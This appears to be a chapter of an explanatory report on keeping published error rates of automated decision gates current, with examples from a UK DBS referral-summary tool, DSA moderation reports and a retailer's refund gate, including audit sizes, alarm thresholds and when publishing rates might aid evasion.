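The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* sets out the format in which British public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. A detailed record can still omit the most important number, the tool's accuracy. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, published a record in October 2026 for a tool that summarises the evidence in each referral. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reports that the record names the three models, lists the risks and describes the testing, but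 that the DBS has published no accuracy figure.

About 16 caseworkers receive the summaries, for roughly 1,200 cases a month. They still make every decision and must review the source documents. The record lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk and proposes training, guidance and quality checks. Illingworth worries most about omission. A summary can leave out a crucial page and still be faithful to the pages it covers, with every citation correct.

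According to Illingworth, the DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted cases and about 140 real ones. If staff had found no serious omissions in those 140, the upper confidence bound would be 2.1%, or up to about 25 summaries with a serious omission each month at 1,200 cases a month. The test was too small to rule out a worrying error rate, but its result would still have been worth publishing. A figure for the whole process would also have to account for how often caseworkers notice omissions.

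### When a published figure expires

An error rate describes a particular gate, a particular group of reviewers and the cases they received in a particular period. It is already old when it appears. Platforms have two months after each half-year to publish their DSA reports, so the oldest decisions in a report can be eight months old. A published rate can stop being true for several reasons:

- **The judge changes.** The retailer may buy a new model, or the provider may switch versions without an announcement.
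- **The rule changes.** In early 2025, Meta relaxed its policies to allow more derogatory language. A removal that was correct under the old policy could be a mistake under the new one, so error rates from before and after measure different things.
- **The cases change.** As shown earlier, a higher share of invalid claims raises the gate's selective error rate. Not every change does harm. In the test by Badshah and colleagues, for example, thresholds still worked after three months of changes in web search results.
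- **The reviewers change.** TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a cut of 41%, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. This doesn't show that their decisions got worse, but an error rate measured with the old staff no longer describes the new one.
- **People adapt.** The head of Appeals Centre Europe told Courthouse News that users replace letters in slurs with symbols, or mix alphabets, to get past automated filters.

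Adaptation is the hardest to spot because a trick that works produces confident automatic acceptances and no complaints. Only an audit of accepted cases reveals it.

### Re-testing the gate

The retailer can watch for most changes with the log alone. It receives about 2,300 claims a week and normally escalates 20% of them. By chance alone, that share would vary with a standard deviation of:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 2,300) = 0.83 percentage points

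An alarm at three standard deviations would go off when the weekly share falls below 17.5% or rises above 22.5%. Real weeks vary more than this formula allows, for example after Christmas, so the retailer should compare the limits with last year's log before relying on them. Other events should also trigger a test.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New judge model or new instructions | Full test before launch |
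| New rule or threshold | Replay stored outputs, review the claims that would move, then audit |
| Escalation rate outside its limits | Find the cause, then audit |
| New product type or language | Escalate these claims until labelled examples exist |
| Many new reviewers, or much less time per claim | Reinvestigate 200 reviewed claims |
| Jump in successful appeals | Audit refusals |
| Six months since the last full test | Full test |

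An audit here means a random sample of recent claims that staff investigate fully, to check whether the published 3.2% still holds. Its size depends on how large a change the retailer wants to catch. Suppose that it wants to notice if the error rate has doubled to 6.4%. With 300 claims, it would expect about 10 mistakes if nothing has changed and about 19 if the rate has doubled. If it treats 16 or more mistakes as an alarm, the binomial distribution gives:

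- a false alarm in about 3% of audits when the rate is still 3.2%
- a correct alarm in about 81% of audits when the rate is 6.4%

Auditing 300 claims at €15 each costs €4,500. Auditing 400 claims and setting the alarm at 20 mistakes raises the chance of catching a doubled error rate to about 89%.

Smaller changes are much more expensive to detect. If the reviewers' error rate rose from 10% to 15%, the whole-process rate would be 4.2%, and the audit of 300 claims would detect the change only about 20% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,100 claims and cost more than €31,000. Reinvestigating claims the reviewers decided would be far cheaper, because their own error rate would have risen by half.

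The procedure after a trigger could be:

1. Record the trigger and the date, and add a note to the published figure that a check is under way.
2. Draw 300 claims at random from those that arrived after the change, and have staff label them without knowing the decisions.
3. If 15 or fewer decisions were wrong, keep the figure and publish the audit result next to it.
4. If 16 or more were wrong, withdraw the figure, escalate more claims of the affected kind and look for the cause.
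5. After the repair, run a full test of 1,000 new claims and publish the result as a new version, with the old one still available.

Passing the audit is a reason to keep the old figure, but it isn't a new measurement. With 10 mistakes in 300 claims, the upper bound is 5.6%, which is higher than the published 4.3%. The retailer shouldn't keep repeating a failed audit until it passes. It should run the full test on any new judge, even if the supplier promises better accuracy, because a more accurate judge can make more confident mistakes.

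### Does publication help people evade the gate?

Companies can object that an honest report also helps people cheat, and the objection has some merit. A fraudster who sees a table with a high false acceptance rate for complex claims can learn to claim that a coat arrived damaged rather than that a parcel never came. A list of known failures could be worse, because a fraudster who reads that "the judge accepts some forged receipts" knows what to try.

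But people already evade gates without such reports. Users who disguise slurs can post something and see whether it stays up, and a fraudster can test the refund gate with a few small claims. The overall false acceptance rate adds little to what they can learn by trying. Honest customers make few claims, so they can't learn in this way how often the retailer wrongly refuses people.

The retailer can publish how often the gate refuses valid claims, for every language and claim type, because those figures give a fraudster almost nothing to use. Detailed figures on false acceptances are riskier to publish, so it could publish the overall rate with its bound and give the breakdown by claim type to an outside auditor. It can describe a weakness in general terms until it has fixed it, and set a date for publishing the details so that a delayed fix doesn't keep them private indefinitely.

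The retailer can keep its thresholds, keyword lists and exact receipt checks private, because readers don't need them to understand an error rate. The version numbers in the report are enough to show that the retailer tested the gate it is now using. If publishing the overall rate alone would make the gate easy to beat, the gate works only while nobody tries hard to beat it, and the retailer should escalate more claims whether or not it publishes the rate.
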